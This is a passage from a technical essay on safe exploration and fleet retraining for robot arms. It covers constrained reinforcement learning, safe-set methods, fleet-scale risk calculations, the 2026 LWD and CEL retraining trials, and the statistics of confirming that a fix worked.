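A robot explores when it tries actions with uncertain outcomes in order to learn. Exploration is unsafe when a bad outcome would cause physical harm. For example, a robot arm can harmlessly try a new way of lifting a plastic jar from above in a closed shop, but trying the same movement with a glass jar beside a shopper is unsafe.

### Exploring without regard to danger

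*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action with a small probability ε at each step. With ε = 0.01, about 63% of 100-step jobs contain at least one random movement. R-max treats untried actions as good until experience shows otherwise, so it would lead a robot arm to try untested movements first. Following one exploratory plan for many steps may do even more harm, because a single random jerk will often miss a nearby jar, but two seconds of steady pushing will knock it over.

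Engineers often guard against this danger with an override. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot helicopter stops following its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong. In a shop, that list would have to include wet bottles, leaning jars, children's hands and any new products the supplier sends.

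*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes several earlier approaches to safe exploration. Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of reaching certain bad states, but designers had to know those states in advance. Garcia and Fernández relied on a backup policy that engineers already knew to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel allowed only policies that let the robot recover from any state it visited, but computing these policies was demanding even for small problems.

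### Harm during learning and harm by the finished policy

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) defines safe exploration as respecting safety constraints both during initial learning and in normal operation. A robot can be safe in one period but not the other. Suppose an arm learns over 1,000 jobs, and its chance of breaking a jar on each job falls steadily from 20% to zero. The finished policy breaks nothing, but the arm broke about 100 jars while learning, and testing the finished policy would not reveal that. By contrast, an arm that practises on plastic jars does no harm while it learns, but its finished policy may crush glass.

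The learning period never ends for a fleet that retrains on its own records. Each version of the policy does the fleet's work and also produces training data for the next version, so a limit on harm has to hold for every version.

### A limit on average harm

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the reward for doing a job separate from the cost of doing harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, look for a policy π that solves

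maximise E[Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)]  subject to  E[Σ_t γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c is the cost, d is the limit, and E is the average over many jobs. With a separate limit, stocking shelves faster does not make up for breaking more jars. The factor γ discounts later costs just as it does later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for only about 13% as much as one at the start.

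Safe exploration requires every policy the robot runs while learning to meet the safety limit, but many algorithms meet it only by the end of training.

Even then, the limit applies to the average cost, so it permits individual accidents. Suppose the cost is 1 for breaking a jar and 50 for hitting a shopper's hand, and the limit is 0.01 per job, without discounting. A policy that breaks one jar in every 100 jobs meets the limit, and so does one that breaks no jars but hits a shopper's hand once in 5,000 jobs. If 500 arms each do 200 jobs a day, the second policy hits 20 hands a day.

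A limit on each job (or "episode") is stricter. If no job may have a total cost above 1, an arm may break a jar but may not hit a hand. When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to specify how often a job may exceed the limit.

A limit on each state is stricter still. It could forbid the arm from moving fast whenever someone's hand is within 30 centimetres, which rules out the situation that leads to the accident. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind. A safety layer adjusts the robot's movements to keep it within the limits, but leaves alone any movement that leads away from a limit, which speeds up learning. The layer can guarantee that the robot stays within the limits only if it has an accurate model of the machine and a correct formula for each limit. Magliano and colleagues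 tested this version of the layer only in simulation, though an earlier version had been used to tune an air-hockey policy on a real robot.

Proofs about average limits usually hold "with high probability", which is easy to misread. If the probability is 99%, there is a 99% chance that the average is within the limit. The proofs do not give the chance that a particular job will be free of accidents.

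### How a robot can enlarge its safe set

Turchetta and colleagues developed a method for exploring without entering any unsafe state. For example, a wheeled robot that brings stock to the arms needs a floor with enough grip. Suppose each spot on the floor has a grip value, the lowest safe value is 0.3, and grip never changes by more than 0.1 per metre.

1. Engineers give it a starting set of safe spots and make sure it can travel between any two of them without leaving the set.
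2. The robot measures the grip where it stands. The measurements are noisy, so a statistical model called a Gaussian process turns them into a lower and an upper bound for every spot.
3. The robot classifies a new spot as safe if the lower bound at some spot in its current set, minus 0.1 for each metre between the two, is at least 0.3. With a lower bound of 0.5, every spot within two metres qualifies.
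4. It rules out any spot that it cannot reach in one move from the current set, and any spot from which it cannot return to that set by a safe route.
5. From the remaining spots, it picks out those where a good measurement would make new spots qualify. It drives to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, measures the grip and repeats the process.

The robot can extend its safe set by another 1.5 metres if the lower bound at the edge of the two-metre circle is 0.45, but by only 20 centimetres if the bound is 0.32.

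The return check in step 4 prevents the robot from getting trapped. Suppose a ramp leads down to a loading bay whose floor has excellent grip. The bay passes step 3, but the robot's motor is too weak to climb back up the ramp. If the only other exit crosses a wet patch, the robot can't leave safely once it has rolled down.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a robot using their method never enters an unsafe state and eventually classifies, to a chosen accuracy, every state that any such method could safely reach. They demonstrated the method with a simulated rover on digital terrain maps.

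Even a perfect version of the method cannot cross an unsafe gap. If a wet strip divides the shop, the robot never learns that the floor beyond it is dry. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for whole policies, since its method finds only safe policies that it can reach through a series of small safe changes. For example, if an arm starts by taking jars from the side and every approach halfway between the side and the top catches the rim, it never learns to take them from above, even if that would be safe.

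### What the guarantees assume

The **smoothness** assumption is that similar states are similarly safe, and someone must know how fast safety can change between them. At the edge of a puddle, grip might drop from 0.6 to 0.1 within a centimetre. A robot that assumes grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre could then drive into the water. Turchetta and colleagues say that safety can't be guaranteed without some regularity of this kind. As with the guarantees for imitation learning, the assumption is doubtful wherever the robot touches objects.

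Turchetta et al.'s method requires an exact model of where each action will take the robot. The methods of Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. let the robot learn this from experience, but they assume random disturbances of a particular form and a known bound on how far the true dynamics can differ from an initial model.

Before it starts learning, the robot needs either a set of safe states or at least one safe policy. Vignola and colleagues explain that without prior knowledge, nobody could certify any policy as safe. That knowledge has to come from a simulator or earlier data, so these methods can extend what engineers already know about safety but cannot provide the initial knowledge.

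### Two experiments on a real car

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, has a cautious backup policy. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then switches to the backup. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it would accept an action with a forecast of 5 but switch to the backup if the forecast were 7. The forecast comes from several neural networks that predict what the robot will do next, and it rises when they disagree.

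SOOPER also trains the new policy in a learned model of the world. Each simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy then receives, as its reward for the remaining steps, a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned. The new policy therefore improves by learning to earn more reward than the cautious policy would, without triggering a takeover.

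Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, samples several models of the robot's dynamics that fit the data and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is within the limit under every model. It also requires each run to visit enough uncertain states for the robot to learn something, until no safe policy can do so.

Both groups, based at ETH Zurich, used a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them, and delays in its motors and in the tracking system made control harder.

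| | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | A cautious policy from a simulator or, in a second test, from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving | 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy |
| Repeats | Five | Three, with 75 runs each |
| Comparison on the car | The starting policy | The starting policy, and a version that checks only the average forecast |
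| Reward | About twice the starting policy's in the simulator-based test | Higher than the starting policy's |
| Cost | Within the limit throughout | Within the limit throughout, with higher costs for the average-only version |

These results are evidence that a machine can improve through its own trials while keeping average harm within a limit, but they don't show that the car never touched a tyre. Both experiments scored a collision by its kinetic energy, so a gentle tap added little to the score, and Vignola and colleagues set their limit to allow minor contact. Both groups also reported average scores across repeats, which could hide a single bad run.

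Neither study compared its method with a different one on the car. Wendl and colleagues tested rival algorithms only in simulation, where SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks and performed at least as well as every rival that also stayed within it. Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL on the car with its own average-only version, which isolates the benefit of checking each forecast separately.

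The proofs also do not fully cover the software that drove the car. Vignola and colleagues' theorem applies to Gaussian processes, and the number of sampled models it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables in the machine's state. The car's state has seven variables, so a 99% guarantee would require about 170,000 models, even with favourable assumed values for the other terms in the formula. Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks on the car, and they state that the theorem does not apply to this version. SOOPER also used neural networks on the car, and its proof applies only if the networks' uncertainty estimates are reliable.

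The number of runs is also small. A fault that caused damage once in 10,000 runs would have a 98% chance of causing none in SBSRL's 225 runs. Both methods also rely on resetting the robot after each run, and both papers list learning without resets as an open problem.

### When conditions change after the proof

A safety guarantee holds only under the conditions assumed in its proof. Suppose the stock robot travels at 2 metres per second and needs 0.34 metres to stop on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. A cautious engineer allows for friction as low as 0.4, which lengthens the stopping distance to 0.51 metres, and the robot learns to brake at that distance from obstacles. Then a cleaner mops the aisle and friction falls to 0.2. The robot now needs 1.02 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. The proof is correct, but it assumed a friction coefficient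 of at least 0.4.

Payloads and joint wear raise the same problem. With the same motor force, stopping distance grows in proportion to the moving mass, so an arm with 5 kilograms of moving parts needs 40% more room to stop after it picks up a 2-kilogram bottle. A worn joint may respond late or overshoot. Because all 500 arms differ slightly, a limit that works on one may fail on another even on the first day.

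Turchetta and colleagues' method is especially vulnerable to such changes because it never removes a state from its safe set. A spot that had good grip in March still counts as safe after someone waxes the floor in April. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) extends the approach to safety that changes over time, and its method checks that the robot will still have a safe action. For example, if grip can fall by up to 0.01 a day, a spot with a lower bound of 0.5 needs a new measurement within 20 days. Designers still have to know how fast conditions can change, and mopping can change a floor's grip in seconds.

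Some of Wendl and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They trained starting policies under one set of dynamics and continued training under another, in simulation and on the car, and costs stayed within the limit. In simulation, costs also stayed within the limit when random disturbances changed the robot's actions by up to a quarter of a full command. These tests show that a sufficiently cautious starting policy can keep costs within the limit despite a difference that engineers have allowed for. They do not cover later changes larger than engineers allowed for.

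Zhou and colleagues advise rechecking cost estimates, uncertainty bounds and return routes after a change in the robot or its surroundings, and pausing exploration if no safe trial is available. Reinstalling an earlier policy may not help, because it cannot restore the floor's friction or repair a joint. They also cite simulations in which methods that helped a policy retain its skills did not reliably keep it safe.

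### The risk across a fleet

Suppose a trial has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing damage. One robot making ten trials a day would do damage about once in 1,000 days. A three-month laboratory study of that robot would have only a 9% chance of including any damage, so the researchers would probably report that the method was safe. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would make 10,000 trials a day, and on average one of them would do damage.

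To reduce this to one a year, the operator would need a risk of about 1 in 3.65 million per trial. A risk of 1 in 36.5 million per trial would keep the chance of any damage in a year to at most 10%. This follows from the union bound, which Zhou and colleagues apply to repeated rounds of learning. It states that the chance of at least one trial doing damage is no more than the sum of the chances for each trial, whether or not the trials are independent. The result is valid only if the risk figure for each trial is still correct when the trial takes place, so a change in the floor can invalidate the whole sum. Attempts to recover from a failed trial and reset the scene add further risk.

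The fleet may do no more harm than a single robot for each thing it learns. If a correction takes 100,000 trials, the expected number of damaging trials is ten, whether one robot makes them over 27 years or 1,000 robots make them in ten days. But the operator of a single robot can stop after the first accident and reconsider. If the fleet continues its trials during a three-day investigation of an accident, its operator should expect three more.

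These are averages, and they assume the risk per trial is known. If all the robots share a flawed estimate of what is safe, many of them may attempt the same unsafe movement at about the same time.

### Whether deployed robots explore at all

An operator can reasonably say that its robots do not explore if their policy always gives the same output for the same input and changes only after thorough testing elsewhere. Other fleets may explore in at least three ways, even if engineers freeze the policy's parameters before release.

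Some policies, such as diffusion policies, sample their actions at random, so two arms facing the same jar may move differently. This randomness becomes exploration only when someone learns from the results. If the operator trains the next version on the successful movements, the fleet is in effect running trials on its customers' shelves, even if nobody planned them.

A robot may also update its policy while in service. Each new policy is untested on that robot, so its first jobs are trials even if the robot always picks the action it rates highest.

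Staged releases, which send a new version to a few robot arms first, are also trials, and the people near those arms bear the risk. The operator experiments by choosing which policy each arm runs, so no single arm needs to experiment.

Vignola and colleagues go further and call every interaction "inherently exploratory" because a robot's model of the world is always uncertain. They are right about the uncertainty, but their definition is too broad to be useful here. An arm that has placed the same carton 10,000 times learns almost nothing from placing it again, and poses little risk. It is more useful to ask how uncertain the outcome is, whether anyone will learn from it, and who gets hurt if it goes badly.

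### The cost of avoiding exploration

An operator that forbids all exploration avoids these accidents, but the gaps in its data remain no matter how many jobs its arms do. The policy may then keep grasping jars from the side and breaking them indefinitely.

The harm from exploration can be compared with the harm from the failure it is meant to correct. Suppose the existing failure breaks 36 jars a year, and learning a correction takes 100,000 trials that break ten. If the correction works, it will prevent as many breakages as the trials caused in about 100 days. The comparison changes if the correction fails. It also changes if a bad trial could injure someone, because a shop can replace broken jars, but faster learning does not compensate a shopper for a broken finger.

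The operator can also make the trials less dangerous. Amodei and colleagues suggest letting a robot explore freely only where people can recover from its worst action or limit the harm, such as high above the ground for a quadcopter. For the arms, this could mean a closed room with a padded floor. A robot could also learn from human demonstrations and then explore only small departures from them. Or it could ask a person to approve risky actions, but it would have to recognise which actions were risky, and it might need to act too often or too fast for anyone to judge.

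### Simulation as a way out

Simulation is the most attractive alternative to trials on real machines. Amodei and colleagues recommend exploring in simulation as much as possible, but they think some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They propose learning about danger in simulation and then exploring cautiously in the real world. SOOPER's test on the car followed this plan, starting with a cautious policy from a simulator and then learning further on the real car.

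Suppose a simulator identifies 99% of the damaging trials in advance, cutting the risk of each remaining trial from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. The fleet of 1,000 robots would then expect one damaging trial every 100 days instead of one a day. The remaining accidents would be the ones the simulator failed to predict, such as a wet bottle that slips on the real arm but not on the simulated one. Running the same simulator for longer would not reveal them. Engineers would need measurements of real bottles slipping to improve the simulator, and they could collect these from a few arms in a closed room before the whole fleet handles wet bottles.

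## Trials of retraining from fleet experience

In 2026, two research groups retrained shared policies on data from real robot fleets and recorded large improvements within hours. Their trials are the best evidence so far that a fleet can correct its own failures. They also count against the strongest version of the argument's third premise, because the robots' own records contained much of what the policies needed. Both groups used two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot and included AgiBot staff, so AgiBot has a commercial interest in the results.

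### Learning which movements lead to success

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single VLA for eight tasks on a fleet of 16 robots. Four of the tasks closely resemble the supermarket arm's work: restocking shelves, moving misplaced items, restocking a freezer with a door, and putting cartons in an open cooler. The other four are making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails, and packing shoes. Each of these four takes three to five minutes and has five to eight steps.

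The method, LWD, works as follows.

1. Engineers train a policy to imitate 337 hours of demonstrations. They then improve it on 652 hours of stored data, which include the demonstrations, earlier successes and failures, and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways of failing.
2. The robots start work with this policy, and a person takes over when one of them needs correcting. The successes, failures and interventions all go into a shared pool.
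3. A value network learns from the pool how likely each movement is to lead to a successful job.
4. Training shifts the policy towards movements with higher estimates, drawing about equally on old and new data.
5. After every 50 training steps, the system broadcasts the new version to the fleet, and the robots carry on collecting data with it.

To keep the value network from overrating movements that nobody tried, the problem described earlier for offline learners, LWD estimates the value of a situation only from recorded movements. A second network predicts how widely the values of those movements vary, and training uses a high percentile of that range. Suppose the records show ten ways of reaching for a jar from much the same position, nine worth 0.4 and one worth 0.8. The average, 0.44, is close to the value of the nine worse movements, whereas a high percentile can reflect the best one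 without considering any untried movement. When the prediction is uncertain, LWD uses a lower percentile. On the long tasks, LWD scored 0.91 with this method and 0.78 with a standard one that learns a single number for each situation.

For the policy itself, training aims at

new probability of a movement ∝ its probability under imitation × exp(value / λ)

where λ controls how much the values matter. The multiplication keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it improves mainly by favouring good movements that it already makes some of the time. A movement with zero probability under imitation would stay at zero however high its estimated value.

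Each method that learned online had four hours, which gave it about 60 robot-hours of new data. Wang and colleagues also ran two rival methods, HG-DAgger and RECAP. HG-DAgger learns by imitating people who take the controls, while RECAP learns from scored outcomes.

| Training | Four shop tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
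| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD, after four hours of fleet work | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

About half of the gain on the long tasks came before the fleet collected any new data. Imitation had used only the demonstrations, so the stored failures and explorations evidently contained useful information that imitation could not extract. This is encouraging for an operator with a large archive, although much of the archive in this trial came from people deliberately looking for problems.

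The scores for the long tasks are averages of partial credit across steps, not success rates. Trained evaluators gave each step 1 point if the robot completed it properly, 0.5 if it needed a second try or made a minor mistake, and 0 if it failed after several attempts. In a six-step task, a score of 0.91 means the robot lost an average of 0.54 points per job. If every lost point came from a complete failure, and no job had more than one, 54% of jobs would include a failed step. If the robot lost only half-points, no job would. The score could therefore mean that anywhere from 46% to 100% of jobs had no failed step. The shop tasks used a plain success rate, but the other methods were already close to the maximum on those tasks.

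LWD's speed also means that a bad policy could reach most of the fleet within a minute, because the published algorithm doesn't test new versions before broadcasting them. In a test of the data system, a new policy typically reached a robot in 38 seconds, and data from a finished job typically reached the training computers in 41. The next version would follow soon afterwards, but it would correct the problem only if the new data revealed it.

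### RECAP and the difficulty of comparing methods

RECAP, published by the American company Physical Intelligence in 2025, also trains a value network, but uses it to label the records. The network estimates how promising the situation was before and after a group of movements. The difference, called the advantage, shows whether the movements helped. If an arm's estimated chance of placing a jar rises from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, the movements in between have an advantage of 0.2. RECAP labels the movements with the highest advantages as good, along with all human corrections. It then trains the policy on good and bad movements together, with the label as an extra input that is always set to "good" when the policy is in use.

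RECAP can therefore learn from failed jobs without imitating the mistakes. It usually works in rounds, in which robots collect data, engineers retrain the policy, and the robots go out again. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes RECAP slow to respond to new conditions.

The comparison in the table needs some caution because the developers of the rival method ran it. They adapted RECAP to eight tasks at once, whereas its published gains were on individual tasks. The other AgiBot trial also included a comparison with RECAP, but its team ran only one round of RECAP and replaced its value network with a separate one for each task. RECAP did worse in both trials under the conditions their teams chose, which leaves open how well Physical Intelligence could have made it perform on the same robots.

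### Using failures to search for successes

The largest trial came in October. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies for five tasks with a method called Collective Experience Learning (CEL). People supplied demonstrations and corrections at the start, but in the main stage they only labelled each job as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. Each policy then imitated the fleet's successes, with extra training on the parts of its task where it tended to fail.

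Suppose an arm tips a jar while setting it down. CEL handles the failure in four steps.

1. It takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the job stopped. Nobody has to mark when the mistake began.
2. It describes each moment by the camera images and the positions of the arm's joints, and searches the fleet's successful jobs for similar stretches. The match has to keep events in order, but the successful arm may have taken up to twice as long over parts of the sequence.
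3. It selects the ten closest stretches, at most one from each successful job, and adds a second before and after.
4. It raises the priority of the movements in those stretches, so that training samples them more often.

A new movement starts with a priority of 0.5. At each search, CEL multiplies all priorities by 0.88 and adds up to 1 for movements in the selected stretches. After one search, a fully selected movement has a priority of 1.44 and an unselected one has 0.44, so the policy practises the selected movement about three times as often. The failed movements affect what the policy practises, but the policy never imitates them.

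The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data. The table gives the success rates before this stage and after it with the smallest and largest fleets they tried.

| Task | Before | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
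| Setting up a phone charger | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

With the largest fleets, four of the five policies improved substantially. The flower policy went from 118 successes to 119, too small a change to show improvement. The phone-packaging policy went from 95 to 118 on a two-to-three-minute task that involves placing five items and closing a box. The policies also succeeded on the two unfamiliar robots, which shows that they had not merely adapted to the quirks of the training machines.

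These policies outperformed people controlling the robot remotely. The six people tested succeeded in 75% of their attempts to package phones, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. A fleet operator who asks such people for corrections may therefore be paying for worse examples than the fleet already produces. The comparison does not cover people packaging phones by hand.

The trial does not separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data. Each robot collected data for about the same time whatever the size of the fleet, so 96 robots collected about 24 times as much data as four. Four robots working 24 times as long might have done as well, or the policy might have needed experience from many slightly different machines. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to buy more robots or run its existing ones for longer.

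### Why the method needs some success to start with

*Learning from Fleet Experience* includes a proof that imitating successes can improve a policy. Let J be the probability that the policy completes a job, and let the job consist of T groups of movements A_t, each chosen after an observation o_t. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises J fastest. A standard result gives

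∇J = J · E[Σ_t ∇ log π(A_t | o_t) | success]

The term in the brackets is the change that would make the movements in successful jobs more likely. Training on randomly chosen movements from successful jobs therefore changes the parameters in the direction

∇J / (T · J)

which is the direction that improves J fastest. If J is zero, there are no successful jobs to imitate and the formula divides by zero.

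A second part of the proof shows when extra practice on weak points helps. It treats the job as a series of stages, where stage k fails with probability φ_k once the robot reaches it. The benefit of practising a successful movement from stage k is then proportional to J · φ_k², where J is the success rate for the whole job. If an arm fails at gripping 10% of the time and at placing 40% of the time, practising the placement is 16 times as valuable. If placing always fails, J is zero and the method learns nothing about either stage, because it stores only complete successes. Robo-COP keeps the good parts of failed jobs, so it could still learn the grip.

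A policy can also satisfy the proof while failing completely in one situation. Suppose 1% of jobs involve tall jars, and the arms always drop them but complete 96% of the other jobs. J is then about 0.95, and training can raise it by improving performance on the other jobs, even if the arms still drop every tall jar. When an arm drops one, CEL looks for the ten closest successes, which all involve shorter jars. The extra practice may help if the right movement for a short jar also works for a tall one, but otherwise it reinforces the wrong movement.

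Rare situations cause similar trouble even when success is possible. The 96 robots completed 9,834 jobs in their main run. If a difficult jar had appeared in one job in 1,000 and the policy had handled it correctly one time in ten, the run would have produced an average of about one success on such jars, with a 37% chance of none.

The third premise therefore fails for situations that the fleet meets often and the policy sometimes handles successfully, because the records then contain the correction. It remains plausible for situations in which every copy of the policy fails. LWD can cover some of these because people take over and their movements go into the pool, but the correction then comes from the people rather than the fleet.

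### Faults in single robots

During the 96-robot run, something went wrong with one or more robots about every 22 minutes. Of the 30 incidents, 19 began with computing or network trouble and nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors. In the other two, a robot was not ready to start. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to these incidents. After a typical fault, the fleet completed 99% as many jobs in the next ten minutes as in the ten minutes before.

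The control software did this by restarting the affected robot's program while the others kept running. It also discarded any movement command from the old program, since the arm might have moved by then. This works because a dead battery in one robot does not affect the other 95. A flaw in the shared policy would not have appeared in these statistics, because every robot would have kept running and repeating the same mistake.

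The robots shared some hardware, so they were not completely independent. One computer ran out of memory and stopped four of them within two minutes, and they did not return to work that day. All 96 also relied on a single network link to the data centre that ran policy inference. The link did not fail during the run, and the researchers' calculations for larger fleets leave out that kind of shared failure.

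In this run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their jobs, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs, even though they all shared a policy. Since CEL imitates only successes, the robots that already work well probably supply a disproportionate share of its examples, so the method could be slowest to help the robots that fail most often.

### When retraining makes a policy worse

A regression is a loss of performance on something the previous version did well. In the CEL trial, the smallest fleet finished below its starting policy on all five tasks. The drops of two or three tests out of 120 for flowers and T-shirts may be chance, but those for phone charging and phone packaging are far too large to be chance. The researchers suggest that small fleets recorded too few kinds of success to match the failures they encountered.

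The details of the training mattered as much as the size of the fleet. With 16 robots, the full method raised the success rate for phone packaging from 79.2% to 86.7%. Four of six variants, each with one setting changed, ended below the initial 79.2%. Success fell to 64.2% when training sampled the successes at random, and to 57.5% when it left out the extra second before and after each stretch. Releasing new versions every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%. An operator who copied the general idea but chose slightly different settings could easily have lowered the fleet's success rate.

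The result for random sampling is consistent with the proof, even though the proof implies that random sampling should also improve the policy. The proof covers a single, sufficiently small change based on successes from the current policy, whereas the real training made thousands of changes and also used successes from older versions. The proof explains why the method can work, but it does not guarantee that a long training run will improve the policy.

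Policies can also regress when retrained on human corrections. When people corrected just one robot through HG-DAgger, success at assembling the stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7% on the two test robots. The researchers think the policy may have adapted to one robot's surroundings and one person's habits. Corrections from eight robots raised success to 80.0%, but with 16 robots it was 63.3%, the same as the starting rate. In the LWD trial, HG-DAgger also lowered the score for making tea, from 0.64 to 0.60.

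The work on Robo-COP, also from October, takes this danger as its starting point. In that system, a language model plans the job and decides when to use the learned policy and when to use hand-written movements. Zhang and colleagues treat each retrained policy as a candidate, which takes over some of the robot's work while the old version stays available as a fallback. They adopt the candidate only if it passes three checks:

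- The robot's overall success rate must not fall by more than a set margin.
- Skills that earlier updates improved must not get noticeably worse.
- A reviewing model must find that the candidate really performs the skills it was trained to improve.

Overall success is not enough to judge a candidate policy, because the old policy may finish a job after the candidate has failed. In simulation, the checks rejected five of 12 candidates. A version of the system that retrained on a fixed schedule and released every policy did only one percentage point better in its final tests than with no retraining. The gain was nine points with the checks and a controller that decided when retraining was worthwhile.

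On one real task, Zhang and colleagues forced an update after the controller had decided against retraining, and success fell from 40% to 20%. This fits the simulated results, but the difference is only four successes in 20 tests, so chance could explain it.

The checks may also have accepted updates that made performance worse. On the three simulated tasks that the original policy could do by itself, Robo-COP succeeded in 80.0% of tests, compared with 89.3% for the same system without retraining. It had adopted updates on two of those tasks. The two systems had also built up different notes about how to do each task, so the updates may not have caused the difference.

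Those notes can also become outdated. If an early policy keeps dropping blocks, the planner may record that it should use hand-written movements for blocks. A successful update makes this advice obsolete, but the planner gets no evidence of this while it follows the advice. Robo-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after each update and lets the planner test it again. Similarly, shop staff who have learned to keep glass jars away from an arm could fail to discover that a new policy handles jars well.

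### Forgetting old skills

Retraining can also worsen performance on tasks that the new data do not include. A network's skills depend on the same parameters, so a change that improves how the arm handles jars may also alter how it handles cartons. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The pilot study of retraining on moved cameras, described earlier, measured a loss of old skills in a VLA.

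Every system except perhaps CEL has some protection against this. LWD draws half of its training examples from the old data and freezes the part of the network that interprets images and language. Robo-COP always restarts from the original policy and trains on everything it has collected. F4R, which rebuilds failures in a simulator, keeps training on the original demonstrations in both of its stages. Yu and colleagues report that F4R's policies succeeded in 93.75% of real tests under familiar conditions.

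The evidence from LWD is encouraging but limited. After the four hours of fleet work, none of its eight scores was lower than before, but they covered the same eight tasks that the fleet had just practised. To measure forgetting more broadly, the researchers would have had to test other tasks that the original VLA could do. CEL trained a separate policy for each task, so its results cannot show whether learning to package phones would damage a shared policy's ability to fold shirts.

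### What task success leaves out

The results measure whether robots finish their jobs, not whether they do so safely. LWD's reward is 1 for a completed job and 0 otherwise. Suppose an arm can place a jar in two ways. One works 97% of the time and never disturbs anything else. The other works 98% of the time but knocks a neighbouring bottle to the floor in one job out of 50. Unless the evaluators count the broken bottle as a failure, training will favour the second way.

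LWD also rewards speed because it discounts later rewards. At its settings, a success five minutes away counts for about 41% as much as an immediate one. The fleet's average time per long task fell by 24 seconds, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer hesitations and retries. But some hesitations are useful near people, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

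The CEL trial counted some kinds of careless contact as failures. For example, the robot failed if it poked the table while assembling the stool, or if it moved the vase by more than two centimetres. But these failures counted the same as three missed grasps in a row, so an operator could not tell from the success rate whether the remaining failures were harmless.

Like the race car's 225 runs, 120 tests are too few to reveal rare accidents. Two ordinary failures in 120 tests is an excellent result for a robot, but at that rate a fleet of 500 arms, each doing 200 jobs a day, would fail about 1,700 times a day.

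People were also present throughout both trials. The CEL robots worked at one site, where staff reset the scene after each job and watched for danger. In the LWD trial, people intervened when they thought a robot needed correcting. These trials show what a fleet can learn with attentive staff nearby, but a supermarket would want its arms to work among shoppers with much less help. Mistakes would also be harder to label without staff, and CEL depends on those labels to decide which movements to imitate.

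Finally, the trials were short. LWD's fleet learned for four hours and CEL's for seven or eight, so neither faced new products, worn grippers or a change of season. Longer use could also bring old failures back. CEL keeps only its most recent successes, and with 96 robots its settings imply room for about 2,400 phone-packaging jobs. At 24 jobs a minute, a rare success could drop out of the store in as little as 100 minutes. The policy might retain the skill, or it might slowly lose it until the failure recurred and the fleet found another success to copy.

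## Checking whether a correction worked

Suppose the supermarket operator releases a new policy that should stop the arms from dropping tall jars, and no arm drops one for a month. The policy may have fixed the failure, or the month without drops may be due to chance. The argument's fifth premise is that an operator has difficulty telling which.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an arm drops a tall jar, and suppose the arms place n tall jars in a row without dropping any. If the placements are independent, the chance of this clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

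(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 100 placements without a drop, the arms could still be dropping 3% of tall jars. To show that they drop fewer than 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 placements without a drop.

A good policy can easily fail this test. If the arms actually drop one tall jar in 2,000, half the target rate, they have only a 22% chance of making 3,000 placements without a drop. A single drop raises the number of placements needed to about 4,700.

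The same reasoning works for a test that includes a failure. In the CEL trial, the flower-arranging policy succeeded in 119 of 120 tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of at most one failure in 120 tests is

(1 − p)^120 + 120 · p · (1 − p)^119

The probability of seeing at most one failure in 120 tests falls to 5% when the true failure rate, p, is 3.9%, so 3.9% is the upper limit by the same standard as the rule of three. Researchers more often report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and has an upper limit of 4.6% here. A policy that failed once in 120 tests could therefore still fail about once in every 22 attempts.

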